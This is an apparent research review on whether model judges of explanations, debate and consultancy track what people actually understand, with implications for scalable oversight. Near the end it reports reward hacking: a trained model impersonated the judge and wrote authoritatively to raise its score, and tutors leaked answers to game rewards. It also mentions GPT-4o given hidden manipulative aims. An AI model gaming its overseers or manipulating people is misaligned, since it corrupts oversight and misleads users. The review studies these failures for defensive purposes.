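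The tailored summaries may not account for all of the improvement. Everyone read the expert-written summaries first, so practice may have helped them with the tailored ones. They had also discussed each topic with the chatbot before reading the tailored summary, which gave them more time on the topic and a chance to have their questions answered.

### Explanations that help people with a task

Other researchers tested whether an explanation helps people answer the question it is about. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. An AI system suggested an answer to each question and was right on six of the ten. One group saw only its answers, and the others also saw an explanation by the model, an explanation by an expert, or the probability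 the model gave to each option:

| What students saw besides the AI's answer | Accuracy | Share of the AI's errors corrected | Rated understanding (out of 5) | Rated clarity | Rated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 27.5% | – | – | – |
| Model's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% | 4.40 | 4.40 | 4.45 |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% | 3.85 | 3.70 | 3.80 |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% | 3.26 | 3.74 | 4.00 |

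The model's explanations had both the highest ratings and the highest accuracy, so here the highest-rated kind of support was also the most helpful. The explanations also helped students notice when the model was wrong, although students still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

The ratings were less useful for comparing the probabilities with the experts' explanations. Students rated the probabilities slightly higher for clarity and trust, although their accuracy was 8.5 points lower with them. With 20 students in each group, these smaller differences may be due to chance. The test also measured help with the question at hand, so it doesn't show whether a student who had read an explanation could answer a similar question alone.

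In the same paper, 27 other students worked through visual puzzles in stages. They solved 37.0% of the puzzles alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. After they also saw an explanation, their accuracy was about the same, at 48.8%, but their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems better than spatial ones. However, the models and explanations also differed between the two experiments, so the type of problem may not explain the different results.

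### A prompted judge compared with people's success

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a direct test of a prompted judge. In the study, language models wrote two plans, or sets of step-by-step instructions, for each of 300 maths and trivia questions. The plans listed what to work out or look up, without giving any answers. The 126 participants said which plan they expected to help them more, then received one of the two at random and tried to answer the question with it.

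This design separates what people like from what helps them, because their choice did not affect which plan they got. The researchers combined accuracy and speed into a single measure of helpfulness, adjusted for each person's skill. People's preferences, six reward models (models trained to predict which answers people will prefer) and GPT-4o as a prompted judge each identified the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

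A mismatch between individual tastes and majority votes doesn't explain this, since people did about equally well with plans they had preferred and plans they had not. Shorter plans and plans that repeated words from the question were more popular, but neither feature predicted success. When people preferred the less helpful plan, they had often missed a flaw or been put off by an unfamiliar method.

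Both the model and the people may have judged the plans better than these results suggest, because it is uncertain which plan in each pair was really better. On average, about seven people used each plan. With that many people, if one plan would lead 80% of people to the right answer and the other 60%, the better plan would come out ahead only about 79% of the time, counting ties as half. Even a perfect judge would therefore have scored well below 100%, although the data on speed would have helped it somewhat. Plans also differ from explanations. People can follow a good plan without understanding why it works, and many of the failures came from carrying out a correct step badly. Still, in this study the model was no better than people at judging which plan would help them more, and neither was much better than chance.

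### When the readers are models

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on language models rather than people, so it doesn't directly show whether people understand highly rated explanations. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of a program that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. In earlier work, model judges had given explanations of this kind average scores of more than 4 out of 5. The same two models then acted as the readers, who had to estimate how far off a forecast was, for example, or predict how it would change if the inputs changed.

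The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and they did harm on one. In that task, the researchers altered some of the inputs to make the forecasts unreliable, then asked readers which forecasts to trust. Readers caught 30% of the unreliable forecasts without an explanation but only 15% with one. The explanations described the altered inputs as if nothing were wrong. In another task, readers were about as accurate and confident with explanations taken from a different week's forecast as with the right ones.

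All of the explanations were of a highly rated kind, so the study can't show whether lower-rated ones would have helped less. The simulated readers also had the numbers that the explanations described. Lukassen and colleagues think that the gap between quality and usefulness may be larger for people, who are more easily swayed by fluent writing. It could also be smaller, because many people can't interpret such numbers unaided and have more to gain from a description. Simulated readers can help researchers decide what to test, but they can't replace studies with people, which Lukassen and colleagues also call for.

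### Conversations with a model

People can also give higher ratings to a style of explaining that leaves them no better informed. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025), 277 people spent up to 15 minutes learning about black holes, the sleep cycle or the board game Quarto from Llama 3.1 70B. Some used a version prompted just to explain, while the others used one prompted to keep checking what they understood and adapt its explanations accordingly.

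With the second prompt, the model asked more questions and gave shorter answers, and people wrote more messages. They also rated the model higher for this style of teaching, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.7 for the simple prompt. But on a test of 14 questions, they scored 74.6%, while people who had talked to the model with the simple prompt scored 75.1%. On questions that required people to apply what they had learned, the scores were 69.5% with the second prompt and 67.0% with the simple one. Neither difference in test scores was significant.

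The test was large enough that it probably would have detected a big benefit from the second prompt. If the two groups were the same size, the prompt's true effect on scores for the 14 questions probably lies between a 4-point drop and a 3-point gain. Scores were more spread out in the group that got the second prompt, so it may still have helped some people and hindered others.

The quality measures for the *Wired* dialogues reward checking prior knowledge and testing understanding, among other acts, so a judge using them would probably have preferred the second prompt. In that group, the acts that correlated with higher test scores were simpler. People tended to score higher when the model gave more information and explanations, or when they explained more themselves, but these correlations were weak (0.15 to 0.17).

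People's ratings of their own understanding rose by 1.3 points out of 5 with either prompt. We don't know whether their actual knowledge rose as much, because the researchers tested it only after the conversation, to keep people from learning from the test. The study also had no comparison group that skipped the conversation, so the 75% could largely reflect what people already knew or could guess.

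### A tutor's level of help and exam results

Rubrics for tutoring often penalise a tutor that gives away the answer, on the theory that students learn more by working it out. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in the records of a university course on AI. The course let 203 students use GPT-4o-mini for programming assignments but not in exams. The researchers had a model classify 14,637 of the tutor's replies by level of assistance: no real help, prompting, hinting, explaining, or solving the task.

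The average level of help a student received explained only one or two percentage points more of the variation in each of three exams than the student's earlier results and the kinds of messages they had sent explained alone. None of these improvements was statistically significant. On the first two exams, students who had received more direct help did slightly better than expected, and on the third they did slightly worse.

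This is weak evidence that the level of help doesn't matter, because the level hardly varied. The tutor had no instructions about how to teach, and it gave an explanation or a complete solution in more than 95% of its replies. The classifier also mostly made mistakes in telling these two apart. When the researchers checked 300 replies, they found 57 complete solutions that it had labelled as explanations. The students also chose what to ask for, and those who asked for solutions may have differed in ability or in how much time they had. An experiment that randomly assigned students to a tutor that gives hints or one that gives solutions could avoid these problems. The study doesn't support the assumption that a tutor with better marks for withholding answers produces better exam results, but it could easily have missed a real effect.

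### The evidence ladder

Adak and colleagues sorted 88 studies of AI tutoring by the strongest claim about learners that each one can support. Their "evidence ladder" has five levels. The examples in this table imagine a tutor that teaches fractions:

| Level | What the study establishes | Example | Studies whose strongest evidence is at this level | Studies at this level or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
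| 1 | A component or a reply works as intended | The tutor identifies the pupil's mistake | 12 | 88 |
| 2 | The teaching is of good quality | Teachers or a model judge rate its hints highly | 49 | 76 |
| 3 | Something changes in the task or the conversation | The pupil corrects the sum after a hint | 17 | 27 |
| 4 | People learn | Pupils do better on a test than a comparison group | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | The learning transfers or lasts | They still do better a month later, or on a new kind of problem | 1 | 1 |

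The ladder ranks claims, not the quality of studies. A careful study at level 2 can be better than a sloppy one at level 4, but it can't show that anybody learned. The counts also aren't failure rates, since many of the 88 studies weren't designed to measure learning. Of the 34 that reported an outcome for the learner or the task, 10 measured learning in people.

A model judge that agrees with teachers can replace them at level 2 for less money, but the study remains at level 2. The counts also don't show how often a tutor that does well at level 2 would do well at level 4. Finding that out requires studies that measure both levels on the same explanations, using tutors or texts that differ enough in quality for a relationship to appear.

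The studies that did measure learning found mixed but fairly hopeful results. In a five-month trial in high schools, an AI system chose practice problems to suit each student in one group. That group did better on a final exam, taken without AI help, than students who had worked through a fixed sequence of problems. Another AI tutor engaged students more than reading did, but they did not learn significantly more in the short term. Adak and colleagues conclude that AI tutors can teach, but that whether they do depends on how they structure their help, whether students engage with it, what they are compared with and when learning is tested.

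An explanation that helps a pupil solve a problem may teach them little that they remember later. Most of the tests in this section took place within minutes of the explanation, and in several of them people could still read it. A rating that perfectly predicted those results might still predict poorly what people would know a month later.

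## What scalable oversight requires of a model judge

An overseer needs to remember an explanation only until they make their decision. For example, an engineer who has to approve a change to a bank's payment software needs an explanation that helps with that decision, even when the change is faulty and the explainer is defending it.

### Consultancy and debate

In consultancy, one AI system argues for an answer, and a judge decides whether to accept it. The judge can be a person or a weaker model. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that this is the usual situation in practice, since most people review a single model's answer. In experiments, a session normally goes as follows:

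1. The judge picks one of two answers to a question and states a confidence.
2. The consultant makes a case for the answer that the researchers have assigned to it, which is wrong half the time.
3. The judge asks questions and the consultant responds, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The judge picks an answer again.

Debate adds a second AI system, which defends the other answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, hoping that lies are harder to defend than to refute. The judge may not be able to find the flaw in a false argument, but the opponent can point it out.

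In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had debaters argue over questions such as what the United States did about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. One debater argued that the government banned them, restricting an existing market, and noted that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The other argued that the government paid for research and then gave up because the idea wasn't viable. Each debater wrote three statements of at most 100 words, without seeing the opponent's statement for the same round.

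### Three jobs for a model judge

Suppose the change to the payment software is faulty. The engineer would have rejected it without an explanation, but approves it after reading a persuasive one. A model judge could have any of three jobs here, and it should give a different answer for each.

If the model gives the verdict in the engineer's place, it should reject the change. If it predicts the engineer's verdict, it should answer "approve". If it grades whether the explanation informed the engineer, it should report that the explanation did harm.

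The third job is the hardest because it includes the other two. To assess whether an explanation made the engineer more likely to be right, the judge has to identify the right verdict and predict what the engineer would decide with and without the explanation.

Being good at reaching correct verdicts can make a model worse at matching people's verdicts. People were right in 57.6% of the debates run by Carro and colleagues, so a judge that was always right would have agreed with them only that often.

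### Assent and discrimination

Oversight requires discrimination, which means that people accept right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose that engineers without explanations approve 60% of sound changes and 40% of faulty ones. With explanations, they approve 85% of the sound changes and 75% of the faulty ones. The engineers assent more often, but the gap between the two rates has halved, from 20 points to 10. If half of all changes are faulty, then

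$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_{\text{sound}} - a_{\text{faulty}}}{2}$$

where $a$ is the share of changes of each kind that the engineers approve. Accuracy falls from 60% to 55%.

If only one change in ten is faulty, the same explanations raise accuracy from 60% to 79%, because engineers now approve most changes and most changes are sound. But the number of faulty changes they approve also rises, from 40 to 75 per thousand changes reviewed. Accuracy on a realistic mix of cases can therefore make harmful explanations look useful, so researchers should report separate approval rates for sound and faulty changes.

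Something close to this happened in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025). In 448 consultancy sessions, people judged claims about COVID-19 with advice from GPT-4o. The published results give these rates of agreement with the consultant's position:

| | Before the session | After the session |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant was right | 62% | 84% |
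| Consultant was wrong | 39% | 63% |
| Gap | 23 points | 21 points |

The consultant was persuasive, but it persuaded people of true and false claims about equally. A judge could have rated how convincing its explanations were with perfect accuracy and still missed that they didn't help.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation. High-school graduates saw a model's answers to hard science and maths problems that they probably couldn't solve, and said whether each answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong. The rates for wrong answers in this table follow from the published accuracy figures:

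| What people saw besides the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 13 |
| Explanation of why the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 17 |
| Full text of the model's reasoning | 76% | 55% | 21 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 21 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only showing people arguments for and against an answer improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't support this, because people told them apart equally well with the full reasoning text. They accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, which is better if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. With only 25 people in each group, all of these differences could be due to chance.

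People's ratings also did not reflect these gaps. Participants rated the full reasoning and its summary as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although the full reasoning tied for the largest gap.

Explanations can save people time without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against documents. With a model's explanation, they worked faster and were about as accurate, but they accepted the AI's answers more often.

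Zhang and colleagues propose a way to separate wrong approvals from wrong rejections. The person accepts a claim only after it passes several small checks, such as comparing two entries in a long conference schedule. They choose the checks partly at random so the explainer can't steer them away from a fault. If each check, as the person carries it out, exposes a false claim at least half the time, a false claim survives five checks at most about 3% of the time. But if a true claim has a 5% chance of failing each check because somebody makes a mistake, it survives all five only 77% of the time. More checks reduce wrong approvals but increase wrong rejections, so an overseer has to set a limit for each.

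### People and models as judges of the same debates

Most experiments on debate test only whether the judge gives the right verdict. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models. The questions concerned ten scientific and technical developments that few people know much about, such as bioprinted organs and quantum computers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played the consultant and both debaters.

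Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not raise it (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Because the debate group started below chance, guessing again would have moved its score towards 50%. Guessing would also have led many of those who started with the right answer to switch to the wrong one, but only 4 of those 38 people did. Of the 54 who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one.

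The difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. The direction in which people changed their minds is better evidence for debate. In consultancy, slightly more people moved away from the truth (22.5%) than towards it (20.0%). Yet confidence rose more in consultancy (from 57 to 73 out of 100) than in debate (from 58 to 68). A judge that treated growing confidence as a sign of learning would have rated consultancy higher.

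High confidence after a debate was some indication that a person was right. Of the people who rated their confidence at 85 or more, 75% were right, but only 28% of the sample was that confident.

The researchers had 89 other people read a debate on one question and then answer a related one, to test whether they had learned more than the answer to the first. For example, someone who had read about the supersonic flight ban had to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the original questions and 58.4% on the related ones. This test comes closest to measuring whether debate informed people, since the debaters had not discussed the answer to the related question.

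Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers, because the final score was almost the same as in the main debate group. However, that score, 58.4%, was not significantly better than chance (confidence interval 49% to 67%), so the result is compatible with both full transfer and no transfer.

The models judged the same debates:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p-value |
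|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

The models started with much higher accuracy, probably because they had learned many of the facts in training. This left them less room to improve. GPT-5.2 gained only about 5.6 points, but this removed 37% of its errors, compared with 28% for people. Limited room to improve can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma-3-4B became less accurate, though. Sonnet's accuracy also fell in consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

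Every model except Gemma was more accurate after the debate than people were. So anyone who only wanted correct answers to these questions would have done better to ask a model, with or without a debate. But this is weak evidence about oversight, because oversight is needed when the judge doesn't already know the answer.

The researchers also tried to create model judges with wrong initial views by telling them to hold a false general belief, such as that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft. Under this instruction, debate lowered Sonnet's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. The accuracy of people who held such false beliefs rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. The researchers told the models to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if they met strong reasons, so a model that kept its view may just have been following the first instruction.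 *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) also found that model judges kept their initial position whichever models were debating, but on questions that have no agreed answer.

### Personas and COVID-19 claims

Rahman and colleagues found a more favourable result for model judges. They ran 448 debates, as well as the consultancy sessions, with 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. GPT-4o played both debaters and could cite scientific sources, and participants could question either debater. Debate raised participants' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it at about 60%.

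When GPT-4o replaced the human judges without a persona, its accuracy with debate was 69.8%. With personas that matched participants' age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, its accuracy was 78.5% if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they didn't.

It is unclear why personas helped here, when false beliefs did so much damage in the study by Carro and colleagues. One difference is that the false beliefs in that study practically implied the wrong answer. A persona's general distrust of masks doesn't settle whether a homemade cloth mask is less effective than a surgical one, so the model could still use what it had learned in training. The judge and the debaters were also the same model, so this is a poor test of whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger explainer.

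Debate's lead over consultancy depends on how often the consultant is wrong. People reached the right verdict in 84% of sessions with a truthful consultant and 37% of sessions with a wrong one. If those rates held, consultancy would be more accurate than debate when the consultant was right more than about 70% of the time. But people would still reach the wrong verdict in most sessions where the consultant was wrong, which are the cases oversight is meant to catch.

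### Critics who may agree

Forcing a consultant to defend falsehoods may also make consultancy look worse than it would be in practice. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) therefore let the debaters choose their positions. A "proposer" solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argues for its solution. A "critic" then declares whether it agrees, and a weaker model labels the solution as correct or incorrect. The researchers compared this with "open consultancy", in which the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

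For each pair of models, the table shows how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1. It also shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what the others had argued, among verdicts that were right:

| Debater and judge | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
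| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, judges endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. The judges therefore got better at telling right solutions from wrong ones and didn't just become more distrustful. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair shrank to 7.3 points.

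Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks the critic's objections. They acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no difference.

When debate helped, the judges' scores were within three points of the critics' own. Using the critic's opinion as the label would therefore have worked about as well. A separate judge is more valuable when the critic might be dishonest, but nobody had assigned these critics a false position to defend.

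### How these results can all hold

The studies differ in what the judge lacked. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people knew little about the topics and the models knew a lot, so people had more to learn from debate. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the judges could see the whole problem but often missed errors in the solution, which a good critic pointed out. Carro and colleagues suggest, based on their own results and earlier ones, that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge doesn't have.

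The studies also differ in what the judge could check. A judge can test a claimed bug by working through the code. But Carro and colleagues included a question on what the consulting firm McKinsey predicted about quantum computers, which a judge can't settle by reasoning about the transcript. If the judge already knows the answer, giving weight to a fluent argument against it can only make the judge less accurate. The COVID-19 debates fall in between, because the debaters cited sources.

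The headline figures also measure different things. The 2026 experiments compare how much debate changed the accuracy of people and models, while the 78.5% and 70.1% in the COVID-19 study are final scores. People can gain more from debate than models do and still end up less accurate, as they did in most of the comparisons by Carro and colleagues.

These differences don't explain why GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved in opposite directions, since both read the same debates and started at about 85%. Carro and colleagues suggest that Sonnet may have been too close to the debaters in ability to benefit, but GPT-5.2 is newer and generally stronger, so it should have been even closer. Both changes are also close to what chance could produce. Until there is a better explanation, developers have to test each judge on the kind of case it will decide.

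### Predicting a person's verdict

Few experiments have tested the second job. Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study provides some evidence, because it compared the models' verdicts with those of individual people on the same claims. After debate, plain GPT-4o agreed with people 67.9% of the time. If its errors had been unrelated to theirs, they would have agreed about 58% of the time, so the model and people tended to get the same claims wrong.

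With a persona, GPT-4o was more accurate but agreed slightly less often (66.1%) with the person the persona described. In consultancy, however, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tests this more directly. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. The researchers paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, then asked eight models to play the original poster and decide whether each reply had changed their view.

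The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 58.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing (kappa 0.178). Some models accepted too many arguments and others rejected too many, but the models agreed with one another more than with people. Both people and models found longer replies more convincing. People were also more easily persuaded by replies that brought in new material, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. Accuracy on this task may have a low ceiling, because people may never have read some of the replies that failed to persuade them.

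Models did somewhat better at predicting how far people's beliefs would move. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, by Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In some conversations, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, such as steering the person towards paid products. Models' predictions of the change in belief correlated with the actual change at about 0.3 to 0.5, though some models consistently overestimated the change and others underestimated it.

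The same researchers tried four existing methods of detecting manipulative or persuasive tactics, and the methods' scores did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed. Detecting a tactic in a transcript is therefore a different task from predicting its effect. Similarly, counting a tutor's questions does not measure what a student learned.

Both studies measured changes of mind regardless of whether the new belief was true. Even a model that predicted these changes perfectly would need the right answers to grade an explanation.

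### Grading whether a person was informed

The third job is the least tested. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, measured the effect of an explanation as the performance of people who studied it minus that of people who studied only examples. This is the difference that defines informing, applied to groups. They then compared this effect with model judges' assessments of the explanations.

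The task was to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to choose the test that comes closest to splitting the possible locations in half. With eight possible locations, a test that splits them four and four provides one bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven provides about 0.54 bits. People learned the strategy on circuits and then had to apply it to blocked water pipes and to searching an ordered list.

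A system of several language models wrote the explanations, and three model judges scored them for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and depth. The judges rated them above explanations from a single model. On two other subjects, the judges also preferred the system's explanations to templates that people had written for earlier studies and that had helped people learn in those studies. In the trial with people, the system's explanations gave no advantage over learning from examples alone. Short explanations by experts helped only people who had performed better to begin with.

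Ai and colleagues conclude that the judges' ratings don't predict learning, and suspect that the explanations were too complex for the task. The results are exploratory. The judges also compared the system with the templates on different subjects from those in the trial, so the trial didn't directly test whether people learn more from the higher-rated of two explanations. More worryingly, some high-scoring explanations contained a critical error about the circuit, and the researchers had to remove these by hand before showing the rest to people.

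A better test would be easy to run because Carro and colleagues have published their data, including people's answers before and after a debate or consultancy. Researchers could give the transcripts to a model judge and ask how likely each person was to move towards the right answer or away from it. A judge that could do this should give low grades to the consultancies in which people became surer of something false. People's first answers would approximate what they would have answered without the explanation.

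### The argument for substitution

Developers who want a model to decide whether explanations have informed an overseer usually can't test the overseer's understanding in every case. They have to rely on an argument with four premises:

1. The model judge's ratings match those of experts.
2. Experts' ratings track what people understand.
3. This is true of the people who will do the overseeing.
4. It stays true when the explainer is more capable than the judge.

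Judges match experts on many specific questions, especially when they have the information needed to answer. They can be better at comparing explainers than at rating single explanations. When Arunkumar asked judges whether acting on an explanation would get a denied request allowed, the two best judges' average ratings each ranked 20 models in almost the same order as a calculation did (rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.98).

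In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), some models agreed with human annotators about the quality of debate speeches as closely as the annotators agreed with one another. But a skilful speech deserves a high mark for quality even when its claim is false, so this agreement doesn't help an overseer decide whether the claim is true.

The evidence that experts' ratings track understanding is much weaker. Even where they do, a judge's ratings can agree closely with the experts' and still not track understanding.

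Developers also can't assume that a finding about one group of people holds for another. The judge that Narayanan studied agreed with experts but not with crowd workers, and the usual correction for noisy ratings didn't reveal the problem. In the COVID-19 study, consultancy lowered the accuracy of people with mainstream beliefs from 63% to 56% and raised sceptics' accuracy from 59% to 64%. A judge that gave each of these transcripts a single grade, regardless of the listener, could not have been right about both groups.

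Developers would not need the second and third premises if the model gave the verdict itself. Its verdict would only have to be correct, and nobody would have to predict what a person understood. But the person would no longer have a part in oversight, which would depend entirely on whether a weaker judge can reliably catch a stronger explainer's errors.

The debate experiments are encouraging for some judges and discouraging for others, but they measure how judges do on average, not against the most misleading case an explainer could find. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own experiments, in which debaters argued for assigned positions. Zhang and colleagues argue that a good average is not enough, because it can hide systematic mistakes, such as a preference for longer answers. A capable explainer could find and exploit those mistakes, so a safe checker needs a known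 limit on how often it accepts false claims, whatever the explainer does. None of the debaters in these experiments had practised against their judges, as an explainer trained on a judge's ratings would have.

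## Training explainers on a model's ratings

Developers can use a model judge to improve explanations as well as to measure them. The explainer writes several explanations, the judge scores each one, and a training program adjusts the explainer to write more like the ones that scored highly. This is a type of reinforcement learning, with the score as the reward. A judge that is good enough to compare two tutoring programs can still provide a poor reward, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, even when the judge scored it highly by mistake.

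### Choosing the best of 16 explanations

A judge can also improve explanations without any training. The explainer writes 16 explanations, and the reader sees only the one with the highest score. Suppose the judge's scores and the amount that each explanation informs people are jointly normal (plotted against each other, they form an oval cloud) with correlation $r$. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, the highest of 16 scores is about 1.77 on average, and

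$$\mathbb{E}[\text{informing} \mid \text{chosen as best of 16}] \approx 1.77\,r$$

If a judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.7 with how much explanations inform people, the explanation it chooses informs them 1.24 standard deviations more than an average one. With a correlation of 0.2, the gain is 0.35 standard deviations. If a standard deviation corresponds to 5 percentage points of readers' accuracy, the first judge adds about 6 points and the second about 2.

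Choosing from more explanations helps even with the weaker judge. The highest-scoring of 1,000 explanations has an average score of 3.24 and informs people 0.65 standard deviations more than usual. The score overstates the improvement by more as the number of explanations grows, but readers never end up worse off as long as the correlation is positive.

This conclusion depends on the correlation being as strong among the highest-scoring explanations as among ordinary ones. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found cases where it apparently wasn't. When models were trained on the verdicts of a judge that didn't have the correct answers, their solutions became more convincing but no more correct. The same happened without training, when the judge chose the best of several solutions to programming and competition maths problems.

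Zhou also notes that a judge's approval rate can exceed a model's accuracy by at most one minus the accuracy, because a judge can't approve more than 100% of the solutions. The judge can therefore overrate the model by at most 5 points when 95% of the solutions are right, but by up to 60 points when only 40% are. This makes the risk greatest on hard tasks, where people also most need help with oversight.

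### How training finds a judge's mistakes

Choosing among 16 explanations exploits a judge's mistake only if one of the 16 happens to trigger it, but training can make a rare trick common. Suppose one explanation in 1,000 contains a phrase that raises its score by five standard deviations but makes it one standard deviation less informative. The phrase would appear in fewer than 2% of batches of 16. Researchers who compared the judge with experts on 200 explanations probably wouldn't see it. Even in a very large sample, it would lower a correlation of 0.70 between the judge's and experts' ratings only to about 0.69. But training rewards the phrase whenever it appears, so eventually nearly every explanation may contain it. The average score would then be much higher, but readers would learn less.

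Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was correct, without seeing the correct answer. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, a pattern known as reward hacking.

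The model had learned to impersonate the judge or another participant in comments it added to its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. It also wrote in an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

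Tricks that fool the judge may also be easier to learn than the skill itself. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, a model trained on the correct answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. A model trained on the judge's verdicts kept more of its reward on new problems. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each question.

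Some faults that spoil a measurement matter less in training. For example, a judge that scores every explanation too high by the same amount does little harm, because many training methods reward an explanation for scoring higher than others on the same question. However, a judge that gives nearly everything full marks leaves the explainer with almost nothing to learn from. Correcting the judge's average with a sample of expert verdicts doesn't solve this, because the explainer learns from the scores of individual explanations.

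### Tutors rewarded for solved problems

A natural alternative is to reward explainers for what the listener can do afterwards. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, combined this with a judge's verdict. Their tutor, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, discussed maths problems with a simulated student, Llama 3.1 8B, which then tried to solve them. A larger Qwen model judged whether the tutor had given away the answer and whether it had been helpful. The reward for each conversation was

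$$\text{reward} = s - \lambda(1 - j)$$

where $s$ is the share of the student's attempts that were correct after the conversation, and $j$ is 1 if the judge accepted the conversation on every check and 0 otherwise. The penalty $\lambda$ determines how much the judge's verdict matters. Suppose one tutor gives away the answer and the student is then always right, while another gives only hints and the student is right 40% of the time. With no penalty, the first tutor gets 1 and the second 0.40. With a penalty of 0.75, the first gets only 0.25, so giving hints is the better strategy.

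The researchers tested the tutors on 500 new problems, using a judge from a different model family to detect whether they gave away answers:

| Tutor | Rise in problems solved (points) | Conversations that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| No penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Penalty of 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
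| Penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Trained on the judge's verdicts alone | 7.6 | 3.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to exploit the test by telling the student the answer. This worked very well because the student then had to solve the same problem that the tutor had just discussed. Tutors with low penalties also hid the answer in trivial questions, such as one asking for the sum of the last two numbers. The choice of test question made this possible, because the answer would have been of little use on a new problem of the same kind.

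The tutor trained only to satisfy the judge, by contrast, rarely gave away answers, but it helped the student less than the untrained tutor did. The untrained tutor may not have taught any better, since some of its advantage presumably came from giving away answers. Still, the judge's approval did not guarantee that the student could solve more problems.

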